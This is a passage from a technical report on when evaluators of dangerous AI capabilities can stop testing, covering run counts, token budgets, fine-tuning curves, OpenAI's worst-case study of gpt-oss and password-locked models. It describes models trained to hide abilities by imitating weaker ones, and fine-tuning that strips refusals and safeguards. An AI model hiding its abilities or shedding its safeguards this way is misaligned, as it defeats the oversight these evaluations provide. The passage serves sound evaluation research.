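None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1%, so the guard for rare successes never switched on. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of about 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the guard, but continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it. For this test, he had set the guard to switch on below 10%. At the default of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it. Evaluators who care about rare successes should probably use a value higher than the default.

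METR's rule depends on which side of a threshold the score is on, but optstop is designed to produce a narrow interval wherever it lies. If a model scores around 5% against a threshold of 60%, narrowing the interval to 5 points takes more runs than the verdict needs. optstop may also stop because the interval has stabilised while it still includes the threshold, and under METR's rule the developer would then have to treat the model as above it.

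The program also makes no correction for repeated checks. Pilditch argues that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the starting assumptions, not on why sampling stopped. That is a standard position in statistics, but it doesn't guarantee how often the intervals will be right. In his simulations, with fixed sample sizes and tasks of varying difficulty, intervals that should have contained the true average 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. A developer who needs METR's 95% should therefore use optstop to decide where to allocate runs, and calculate the final interval with a method that corrects for repeated checks.

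### When the model never succeeds

The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a misleading result when every run fails. With 0 successes in 10 runs, the standard error is zero and the interval is 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. On the small evaluations, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval contained the true success rate about as often as their confidence level implies.

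For a row of failures, the calculation is simple enough to do directly. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be 26%, and if all fifty fail, it could still be 5.8%. At 5.8% per try, an attacker with 50 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The table considers the same attacker after longer series of failed runs.

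| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that 50 tries at that rate bring a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 2,921 | 0.1% | 5% |

The second row shows 95% because the attacker has as many tries as the evaluators had runs. Whenever those numbers are equal, the highest success rate the evaluators can't exclude is one that gives the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold that chance to 5%, the evaluators need about 58 failed runs for each try the attacker gets.

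The calculation assumes that each try has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. If the attacker's attempts on one target all fail for the same reason, 50 failures are much weaker evidence than the table suggests. If an evaluator instead fails once on each of 50 different tasks, the bound applies to the average success rate across the tasks, but the attacker may be free to choose the easiest one.

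AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much luck can matter in small samples. The model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that no earlier model had finished it. If the model's true success rate is 30%, a team that ran only three attempts would see no complete attack about a third of the time. Even with ten attempts, the results are compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%.

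METR nevertheless scores the average over runs rather than counting a task as solved after one success. Its tasks are mostly routine steps, and an autonomous AI system would have to chain dozens of them together. A model that manages each step 10% of the time would complete three in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Counting a task as solved after any success would also make results vary more from one evaluation to the next, and would give developers more room to rerun the tests until they got the result they wanted.

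METR's reasoning doesn't apply to dangers where a single success is enough, such as building a biological weapon. For these tasks METR suggests something like ten times the token budget, which the model can divide among parallel attempts, retries and one long attempt. This partly reproduces an attacker's persistence, but evaluators would still need many such trials to exclude a low success rate. On The Last Ones, where each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 2,921 attempts could use about 292 billion. Evaluators can't do enough runs of that size to exclude rare successes by counting failures, so they have to extrapolate from the runs they can do.

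## Stopping when more computation no longer raises the score

Evaluators can spend computation on more attempts or on longer ones. A longer attempt gives the model room to explore, notice a mistake and try something else. This suggests raising the token budget until the score stops rising. However, the score can stop rising either because the model has reached its limit or because something in the test keeps it from using the extra tokens, and the two look the same on a graph.

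### AISI's experiment

The most thorough evidence comes from the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to large software projects), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical questions). They also reused AISI's results on The Last Ones and on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks.

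The largest budget per attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. These budgets far exceed what a model can read at once (200,000 tokens for the most limited model). So when an attempt on any of the five main benchmarks passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it, a technique called context compaction.

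On those five benchmarks the model could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In one version, it was told after each answer whether that answer was correct, and the attempt ended with the first correct one. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each version. To save tokens, an attempt was ended early if another model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

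### The slope at the cap

For each attempt, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best result. The cumulative curve y(t) is the percentage of attempts that succeeded within t tokens. Where a benchmark gives partial credit, the curve averages each attempt's best score so far. A single set of long attempts therefore also gives a score for every smaller token budget.

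The curve can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring is appropriate when an attacker can check the answers, for instance by running an exploit, but it overstates the model's capability when the attacker can't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of each attempt without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

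To describe how fast the curve is still rising at the largest budget, or cap, they calculate a slope:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate g is the number of points gained over the last doubling of the token budget, divided by log₁₀(2) (about 0.301) to convert it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if g is below 1. They use this to describe their curves, not as a stopping rule, but a developer might be tempted to use it as one because it needs no attempts beyond those already made.

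In the invented example, the developer's model scored 39.5% with 5 million tokens and 41% with 10 million. That is a gain of 1.5 points per doubling, or about 5 points per tenfold increase (1.5 / 0.301). This is about five times AISI's limit for weak growth, which is 1 point per tenfold increase (0.3 points per doubling). The same result would count as saturated under a limit of 2 points per doubling (6.6 points per tenfold increase). Developers who quote a limit should therefore say whether it is per doubling or per tenfold increase.

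### Where the curves were still rising

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than the limit for weak growth at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models on The Last Ones were still above that limit at 100 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and every model levelled off on HealthBench.

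McFadyen and colleagues also compared scores at the cap with scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column of the table shows each average gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget, to put the benchmarks on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
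| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose by 1.3 points when the budget grew by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, so TerminalBench was rising faster than Humanity's Last Exam, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-Bench Pro as showing little headroom. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than it looks, because the set contained only 12 problems and the gain varied between models by almost as much as its average.

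Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with almost no exceptions. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models didn't improve noticeably faster than older ones once they had begun to succeed.

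A budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon of the best current models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer who keeps the same budget from one model to the next would underestimate both the new model's capabilities and the speed of progress.

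Some studies suggest that curves of this kind may not level off within an affordable range. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the original study of The Last Ones, reported steady gains with the logarithm of the token budget and no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues, who added newer models, found that scores for two of their five models had levelled off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system improved throughout, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. If that pattern is common, most models will eventually pass any test based on a small slope while their scores are still rising slowly.

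### A verdict that depends on one success

The slope depends only on attempts that first succeed in the upper half of the token budget, and there may be very few of them. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks make 355 attempts, so each success adds 0.28 percentage points to the score. If only one attempt first succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens, the slope is 0.94, which counts as weak growth, but if two do, it is 1.87, which is too high to count as weak.

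Chance can easily determine which of those outcomes occurs. A model that averages two late successes per 355 attempts will produce one or none about 41% of the time. The finding that all ten models exceeded the limit is much stronger than the finding for any one model.

Even a perfectly flat curve does not rule out a positive slope. If none of the 355 attempts succeeded in the upper half of the budget, the formula for a row of failures gives an upper limit of 0.84% on the late success rate at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a slope of 2.8. To show that the slope is below 1, the evaluators would need about 994 attempts without a late success, or 14 per task instead of five. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and they apply only to the average for this set of tasks.

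A developer using the slope to decide when to stop should therefore compare its limit with the top of the plausible range, not with the estimate. Suppose the invented developer made ten attempts at each of its 100 tasks. Its 1.5-point gain then comes from 15 late successes, and the true slope could be about 3 to 8 points per tenfold increase. Even the bottom of that range exceeds AISI's limit of 1. The top exceeds the more generous limit of 6.6, so the developer fails that limit too, although its estimate of 5 would have passed.

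An average over many tasks can also hide progress on the hardest ones. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report on tests with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a set of 71 tasks, that would be about six. If the model solved each of them in one attempt out of five, the average would rise by 1.7 points, or 2.4 points per tenfold increase in budget. That increase is small, but the model would have gone from never solving six difficult tasks to sometimes solving them, and those could be the tasks that most resemble a serious attack.

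AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which are based on whether the set of tasks within the model's reach has stopped growing. This would prevent more reliable success on easy tasks from being mistaken for progress on hard ones. The check is more relevant to an inability argument than the average score is, but it takes more attempts because a task counts as within reach only after two successes.

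### Plateaus that the test creates

Besides limiting tokens, many evaluations stop the model after a certain time or number of turns, where a turn is one round of action and response. When one of these limits ends the attempt, the curve goes flat because the remaining tokens go unused. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro usually allow 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate is equivalent to 473,000 to 16 million tokens. An evaluator who raised the token budget to 30 million but kept a 50-turn limit would see a plateau at around half a million tokens with almost any model.

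Readers of published results often can't check whether more computation would have raised the score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 didn't state a token limit, 47 didn't state a time limit and 57 didn't state a limit on turns.

Poor handling of context has a similar effect. When an attempt outgrows the model's context window, the scaffold has to end it, drop earlier material or summarise it. A model that loses its notes on a network may use the next million tokens rediscovering what they contained. AISI says that older models' scores levelled off quickly on cyber tasks because the models had trouble keeping track of their situation, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. AISI and Irregular both gave their models a way to compress the history, and found that recent models made productive use of budgets 10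 to 50 times larger than usual. They couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

A model may also stop improving because nobody tells it that its answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they didn't. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before the cap. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, was still improving at 5 million tokens when it received feedback.

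The relevant curve depends on the danger being evaluated. Someone attacking a computer network usually finds out whether an exploit worked, so an evaluation that withholds this information would understate the risk. Someone designing a pathogen may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result, so giving the model instant feedback would make it look more useful than it is.

### Runs that end before the budget does

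Raising the cap on computation has no effect on a model that stops before reaching it. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by METR researcher joelbkr, describes this problem on PostTrainBench, which gives a model ten hours to improve a smaller one by further training. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score better.

The HealthBench curve, the flattest in AISI's study, has the same weakness. Without feedback, every attempt ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and none used up its 10 million tokens. With feedback, 0.5% of attempts used them up. The flat curve shows that the models soon settled on an answer under this protocol, but it is poor evidence of what they would have achieved with 10 million tokens of fresh work.

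Using their existing runs, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that had the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. With ten attempts, the average score rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

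Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and it scored 17% of them more than 0.2 above the grade two stronger models agreed on, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors average out because the grader scored answers too low about as often. But taking the best of ten attempts favors those that were graded too high. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam almost never marked a wrong answer as correct, so the 19-point gain there is more convincing.

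METR had a similar experience with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. According to joelbkr, staff were confident that the curves would soon flatten, since the models of the time seemed far too weak for the tasks. Scores from single attempts did usually level off, but the best score from a growing number of attempts kept rising. A curve from single long attempts therefore supports a claim of saturation only for single long attempts. Evaluators can at least reanalyse their existing runs, as AISI did, to see whether dividing the tokens differently would raise the score.

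Sometimes more computation really does stop raising the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates an attack from security logs. Success on Cybench rose with the spending budget, typically because agents could explore for longer and had more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, agents often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the crucial field or skipped a necessary check, and the score hardly moved. A developer who claims a plateau should likewise be able to show that the model still had tokens, turns and time available in its failed attempts, and that it used them without getting closer to a solution.

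### A curve can also rise for the wrong reason

When METR compared Claude Code with its own scaffolds, it plotted Claude Opus 4.5's score against tokens used and found no clear plateau at the cap of 8 million. METR (2026) notes that an agent running out of tokens might rush to submit much of its work at the end, which would push the curve up just before the cap. To check, METR decided to measure the time horizon again with 32 million tokens.

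Evaluators read the score at half the budget from attempts that had the whole budget available. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure ability, notes that this is equivalent to running separate attempts at the smaller budget only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to come. A person with a week to finish a job starts differently from someone with a day. Similarly, a model told it has 10 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring. Its score at that point will then be lower than if 5 million had been the limit from the start, which makes the measured slope at the cap too steep.

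*Beyond Success Rate* considers comparisons between budgets most credible when evaluators apply the smaller budget afterwards to the same completed runs. This removes differences due to luck, since the same run supplies both scores. METR says it is unclear how much a model's expectations about its budget matter in practice. The error they introduce is at least on the cautious side, because it makes elicitation look less complete than it is. A developer who suspects this error can rerun the test with a larger budget, which is more informative than the slope of the scores anyway.

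### Choosing the cap

Any claim that scores have plateaued depends on the most computation the evaluators tried, and some common caps are chosen for reasons unrelated to safety. AISI measures its published trend in cyber time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the cap keeps results comparable. Help Net Security reported that without it, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon reliably. These are good reasons to cap computation in a study of trends, but an inability argument needs a cap high enough to give the model a fair chance to succeed.

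Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as successes appear, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators can avoid overspending by finding the budget where cost per success is lowest.

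The invented example shows that that budget is too small for an inability argument. With ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks, 395 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded within 5 million tokens, using an average of at most 13 million tokens per success. If the unsuccessful attempts all continued to 10 million, they used about 3 billion more tokens and produced 15 more successes, or one for every 200 million. The number of tokens needed per success was therefore already rising while the score was still climbing by 5 points per tenfold increase in the token limit for each attempt. An attacker who needs to break into one particular system may be willing to use 15 times the average number of tokens.

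Under METR's 2024 protocol, the spending limit for a model's computation on each task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour needed to do it. METR chose this level because it mostly rules out dangers in which AI systems have to compete economically with people. It acknowledged that a model that succeeded at twenty times the human cost might still be a concern, but said that agents at the time generally didn't make good use of much more computation. AISI's results show that this is no longer true, at least for cyber tasks.

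METR's rule is more demanding than current practice. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $2,000, so the rule would require a budget of at least $4,000 per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for AISI's attempts of up to 100 million tokens. At that price, $4,000 would buy about 5 billion tokens, 50 times AISI's largest token budget. As prices fall, the number of tokens the rule requires rises, because the same sum buys more.

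Few evaluators could afford to run a whole suite that way. METR allows them to stop a harder task early if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. This saves money, but attempts that would succeed between 10 million and 50 million tokens may well look hopeless at 9 million. A safer way to save money would be to give the full budget to a random sample of the attempts that are still unsuccessful, and estimate from those how many of the others would have succeeded.

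Another guide is AISI's comparison of the time a task would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, the two followed a power law with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. In round figures, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

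AISI's summary doesn't specify which quantity is raised to the power, and the cap depends considerably on the answer. If tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, a task that takes ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If human time grows as tokens to that power, the task needs 10 to 27 times as many. The round figures fit the second reading better, because going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by only 60, while going from thousands to millions multiplies tokens by about a thousand. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, also supports the second reading. In its data, tasks that took humans ten times as long used roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

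Suppose the longest tasks in the invented suite would take a skilled person eight hours, and an hour-long task needs 3 million tokens. The eight-hour tasks would then need 13 million to 58 million tokens, depending on the exponent and its direction, so the developer's cap of 10 million would cut off every attempt at them.

The mix of tasks can create a plateau. AISI suggests that its curves rise smoothly because each larger budget makes some more of the longer tasks solvable. If a suite contained many tasks of under an hour, many of eight hours and nothing in between, the score could be nearly flat from 5 million to 10 million tokens and start rising again above 13 million. A developer should therefore compare the token cap with the longest tasks before drawing conclusions from the slope.

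The power law gives only a minimum token budget. It describes the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed, so a typical successful attempt uses more. It also leaves out every task that no model solved, some of which may only have needed more tokens. AISI says that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend and that it has tested the relationship only in cyber and software work. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that human time is a good predictor overall of how hard they are for AI systems, though the relationship has a notable kink for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

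Some models' scores will still be rising at the highest token cap a developer can afford. METR observes that a model has no plateau score if its curve never levels off, and the ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks had not levelled off at 50 million tokens. A developer in that position can't claim that elicitation is saturated with respect to tokens, but it can report the score with the budget and the slope, and include in A whatever a named attacker could gain by spending more. In the invented example, if the slope held, an attacker with ten times the budget would gain 5 of the 19 points that separate the model from the threshold.

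## Stopping when more fine-tuning no longer raises the score

Fine-tuning, unlike a larger token budget, changes the model's weights. The standard inability argument relies on fine-tuning to bring out the model's ability, so evaluators need to know when they have trained the model enough. The obvious rule is to keep training until the score levels off.

### A separate curve for each method

A fine-tuning effort curve plots the model's score on held-out tasks against the amount of training. The horizontal axis can show the number of examples or training steps, the computation used, or the quality of the data. Each training method needs its own curve. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

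Suppose a developer fine-tunes a second invented model and gets these results:

| Training | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| 100 examples | 27% | 7 points |
| 1,000 examples | 30% | 3 points |
| 10,000 examples | 31% | 1 point |
| Change to reinforcement learning | 39% | 8 points |

The last tenfold increase in examples added only one point. A developer that had decided to stop once a tenfold increase added less than 2 points could claim that elicitation was saturated at 31%. But RL then added 8 points, so the plateau was a limit of supervised fine-tuning on those examples, not of the model. If the capability threshold were 36%, the measured score would be below it before RL and above it afterwards.

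The RL curve may level off too, but 39% wouldn't necessarily be the model's limit either. Better examples, a different grader or a better scaffold during training could each raise the score further, and the developer has to allow for these possible gains in A.

Evaluators can produce a curve over training steps from one training run by saving copies of the model along the way and testing each copy. A curve over examples needs a new training run for every dataset size. Training is also partly random, so the same data may produce a better model on one run than on the next. Evaluators have to repeat the training to measure this variation, because testing one trained model many times doesn't show it. In the table, the gain from 30% to 31% could easily be noise. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 4.6 points before counting any variation between training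 runs.

### A flat stretch can come before the rise

RL curves often have the shape of a stretched S when the computation is on a logarithmic scale. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the researchers tested their models on 1,000 held-out problems after every 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each problem, and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (H / C)ᴮ)

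R(C) is the score after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting score, and L is the ceiling that the curve approaches. H is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the work used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the formula separates raising the ceiling from reaching it faster, two effects that people often confuse. An inability argument depends mainly on the ceiling, unless the attacker's budget is too small to get near it.

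A slow rise in the score doesn't by itself show whether the model is near its ceiling or has only begun to improve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between them after 100 units of computation, with B equal to 1. Its score rises from 20.4% to 23.6% between 1 and 10 units, and from 56.4% to 59.6% between 1,000 and 10,000 units. Both increases are 3.2 points, but the model still has 36 points to gain at 10 units and less than half a point at 10,000.

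Most evaluators will never fine-tune long enough to reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it typically appears only late in training, far beyond what most RL training on a limited budget reaches. The paper compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one, in which the score rises by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in computation and never levels off. Both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly. The data are therefore compatible with either a ceiling or no ceiling, so a ceiling estimated by fitting the S-shaped formula is partly an assumption. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

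The score may also stay near zero for a long time and then jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes this pattern in models from two families, on tasks ranging from programming puzzles to simulations of bouncing balls. A theoretical paper, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), explains why it can happen on long tasks. The grader rewards only a correct final answer, so until the model can complete all the steps, its few rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it almost nothing. Once it begins to succeed by sound methods, the rewards become informative and the score climbs quickly.

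Dangerous tasks often have this structure. A capture-the-flag exercise gives no credit until the model finds the flag, so repeated zeros during RL are weak evidence that more training wouldn't help. Evaluators can look for progress that the score doesn't register, such as the number of steps the model completes before it fails. The last version of the model also may not be the best one. In one run in *RL Grokking Recipe*, continued training eventually made performance collapse.

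Some published curves track a model's willingness to help with harmful requests instead of its ability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studied safeguards that are supposed to survive further training, using 72 training runs on four models. In every run the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, six safeguards made almost no difference by the end: the protected versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version scored 0.528. An evaluator who stopped after a little training could mistake a weakening safeguard for a limit on the model's ability.

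Fewer such curves exist for dangerous abilities themselves. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning closed about 39% of the gap between an open-weight model and a stronger closed-weight one on hazardous chemistry tasks, and that the gain grew with the amount of training data.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

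Before OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, by training it further (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

They specified the attacker's budget, which many evaluations don't do. Their attacker has technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and roughly seven figures in US dollars to spend on compute, but can't build a model of this quality from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used the RL methods that OpenAI considered its most effective.

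The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and further fine-tuning seemed unlikely to bring it much closer. Training the model not to refuse brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

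They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the High threshold, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too.

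In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the others, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

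Training for cybersecurity helped much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models could complete any of the five simulated network attacks unaided.

### Why OpenAI thought it had done enough

For biology, Wallace and colleagues published a curve of score against training steps on one test of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The model at first refused most of the questions, but its score rose past the expert baseline of about 20% during training. Part of this rise came from the model refusing less and part from greater ability. A separate version of the model, trained only not to refuse, helps separate the two effects.

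The case for stopping depends little on that curve. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used the score on a separate benchmark to decide when to end the training. They then tried other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts and a scaffold that chose the best of several actions at each step. They report that none added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

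That is a sensible way to test whether a plateau is specific to the method. It doesn't show that every open method would fail, but it is much stronger evidence than a single RL curve. The comparable check in biology was narrower. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, which did not improve the score.

They also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. Their formula for the share of challenges solved within k attempts is:

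1 − (1 − p)^(kᵅ)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and tend to fail for the same reasons if α is lower. For example, if p is 5% and α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is 40% instead of 99%. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this number of attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

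Their explanation of the small gains in cybersecurity is less reassuring than they suggest. Removing refusals could not help because the original model never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most of the remaining failures were general ones: the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in such skills, so training specific to cybersecurity could not be expected to add much. But under METR's 2024 guidelines, many of these failures would count as spurious, and evaluators would have to deal with them before stopping. The plateau may show only that more cybersecurity training was the wrong way to fix these failures.

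OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss similarly says the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues also list among their limitations that their training sets were small and incomplete, and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

The comparison with o3 also replaces a numerical threshold with OpenAI's judgement about another model, so any mistake in that judgement carries over. METR (2025) pointed out that o3 was close to the High threshold in biology. It had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. Much of the argument therefore depended on one test. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding training data aimed at finding such errors and writing a new test of this skill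 from unpublished procedures. Every model scored below the expert level on both tests.

### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers labelled urgent.

METR contributed 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA for errors, train the model on data closer to that test, and state what computing resources, skill and data it assumed the attacker had. It also asked how scores changed with more computation at test time, and how many failures were refusals before and after the training. Meeting these requests would help a reader decide whether a score stopped rising because of the model's limits, problems with the test or too little elicitation effort.

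METR found that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI said it made the decision through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can see S but not T, and can't tell how much room the developer left for A and M.

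The review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could implement within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or whether someone with more resources than the stated attacker could make the model dangerous. For example, METR says a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively and then release its own weights. The effort curve for the first attacker would not account for this second round of fine-tuning, which someone else would fund.

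OpenAI rejected a recommendation to run all the evaluations with a scaffold that picks the best of several answers. It had partly tested such scaffolds elsewhere and expected little further gain. That expectation may have been right, but it is a forecast about an untried combination of methods, so it belongs in A as an allowance rather than in S as a result.

### Testing the procedure on a known hidden ability

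Laboratories check a chemical test by running it on a sample that contains the substance. Evaluators can do the same with a positive control, which is a model with an ability that someone has deliberately hidden. They apply the procedure they used on the real model and see how much of the ability comes back:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (true score − score while hidden)

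If the control scores 20% while its ability is hidden, 60% when it is not, and 50% after elicitation, the procedure has recovered 75% of the hidden ability. A plateau in the real model's score is stronger evidence that little ability remains hidden if the same procedure recovers nearly everything from the control.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, developed an early version of this test. They trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measured their true ability. They then tried to recover that ability without the password on coding, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions.

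On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each short answer carries less information. Training on one kind of problem could also recover ability on other kinds.

When the demonstrations came from the weaker model Llama-7B, the locked model did better than its teacher but levelled off below its own true ability, however many examples it saw. An evaluator who didn't know the password would have seen the score level off with either good or poor demonstrations, and only the control showed that the poor ones had left some ability hidden. Even good reference answers failed to bring out the full ability at criticising code.

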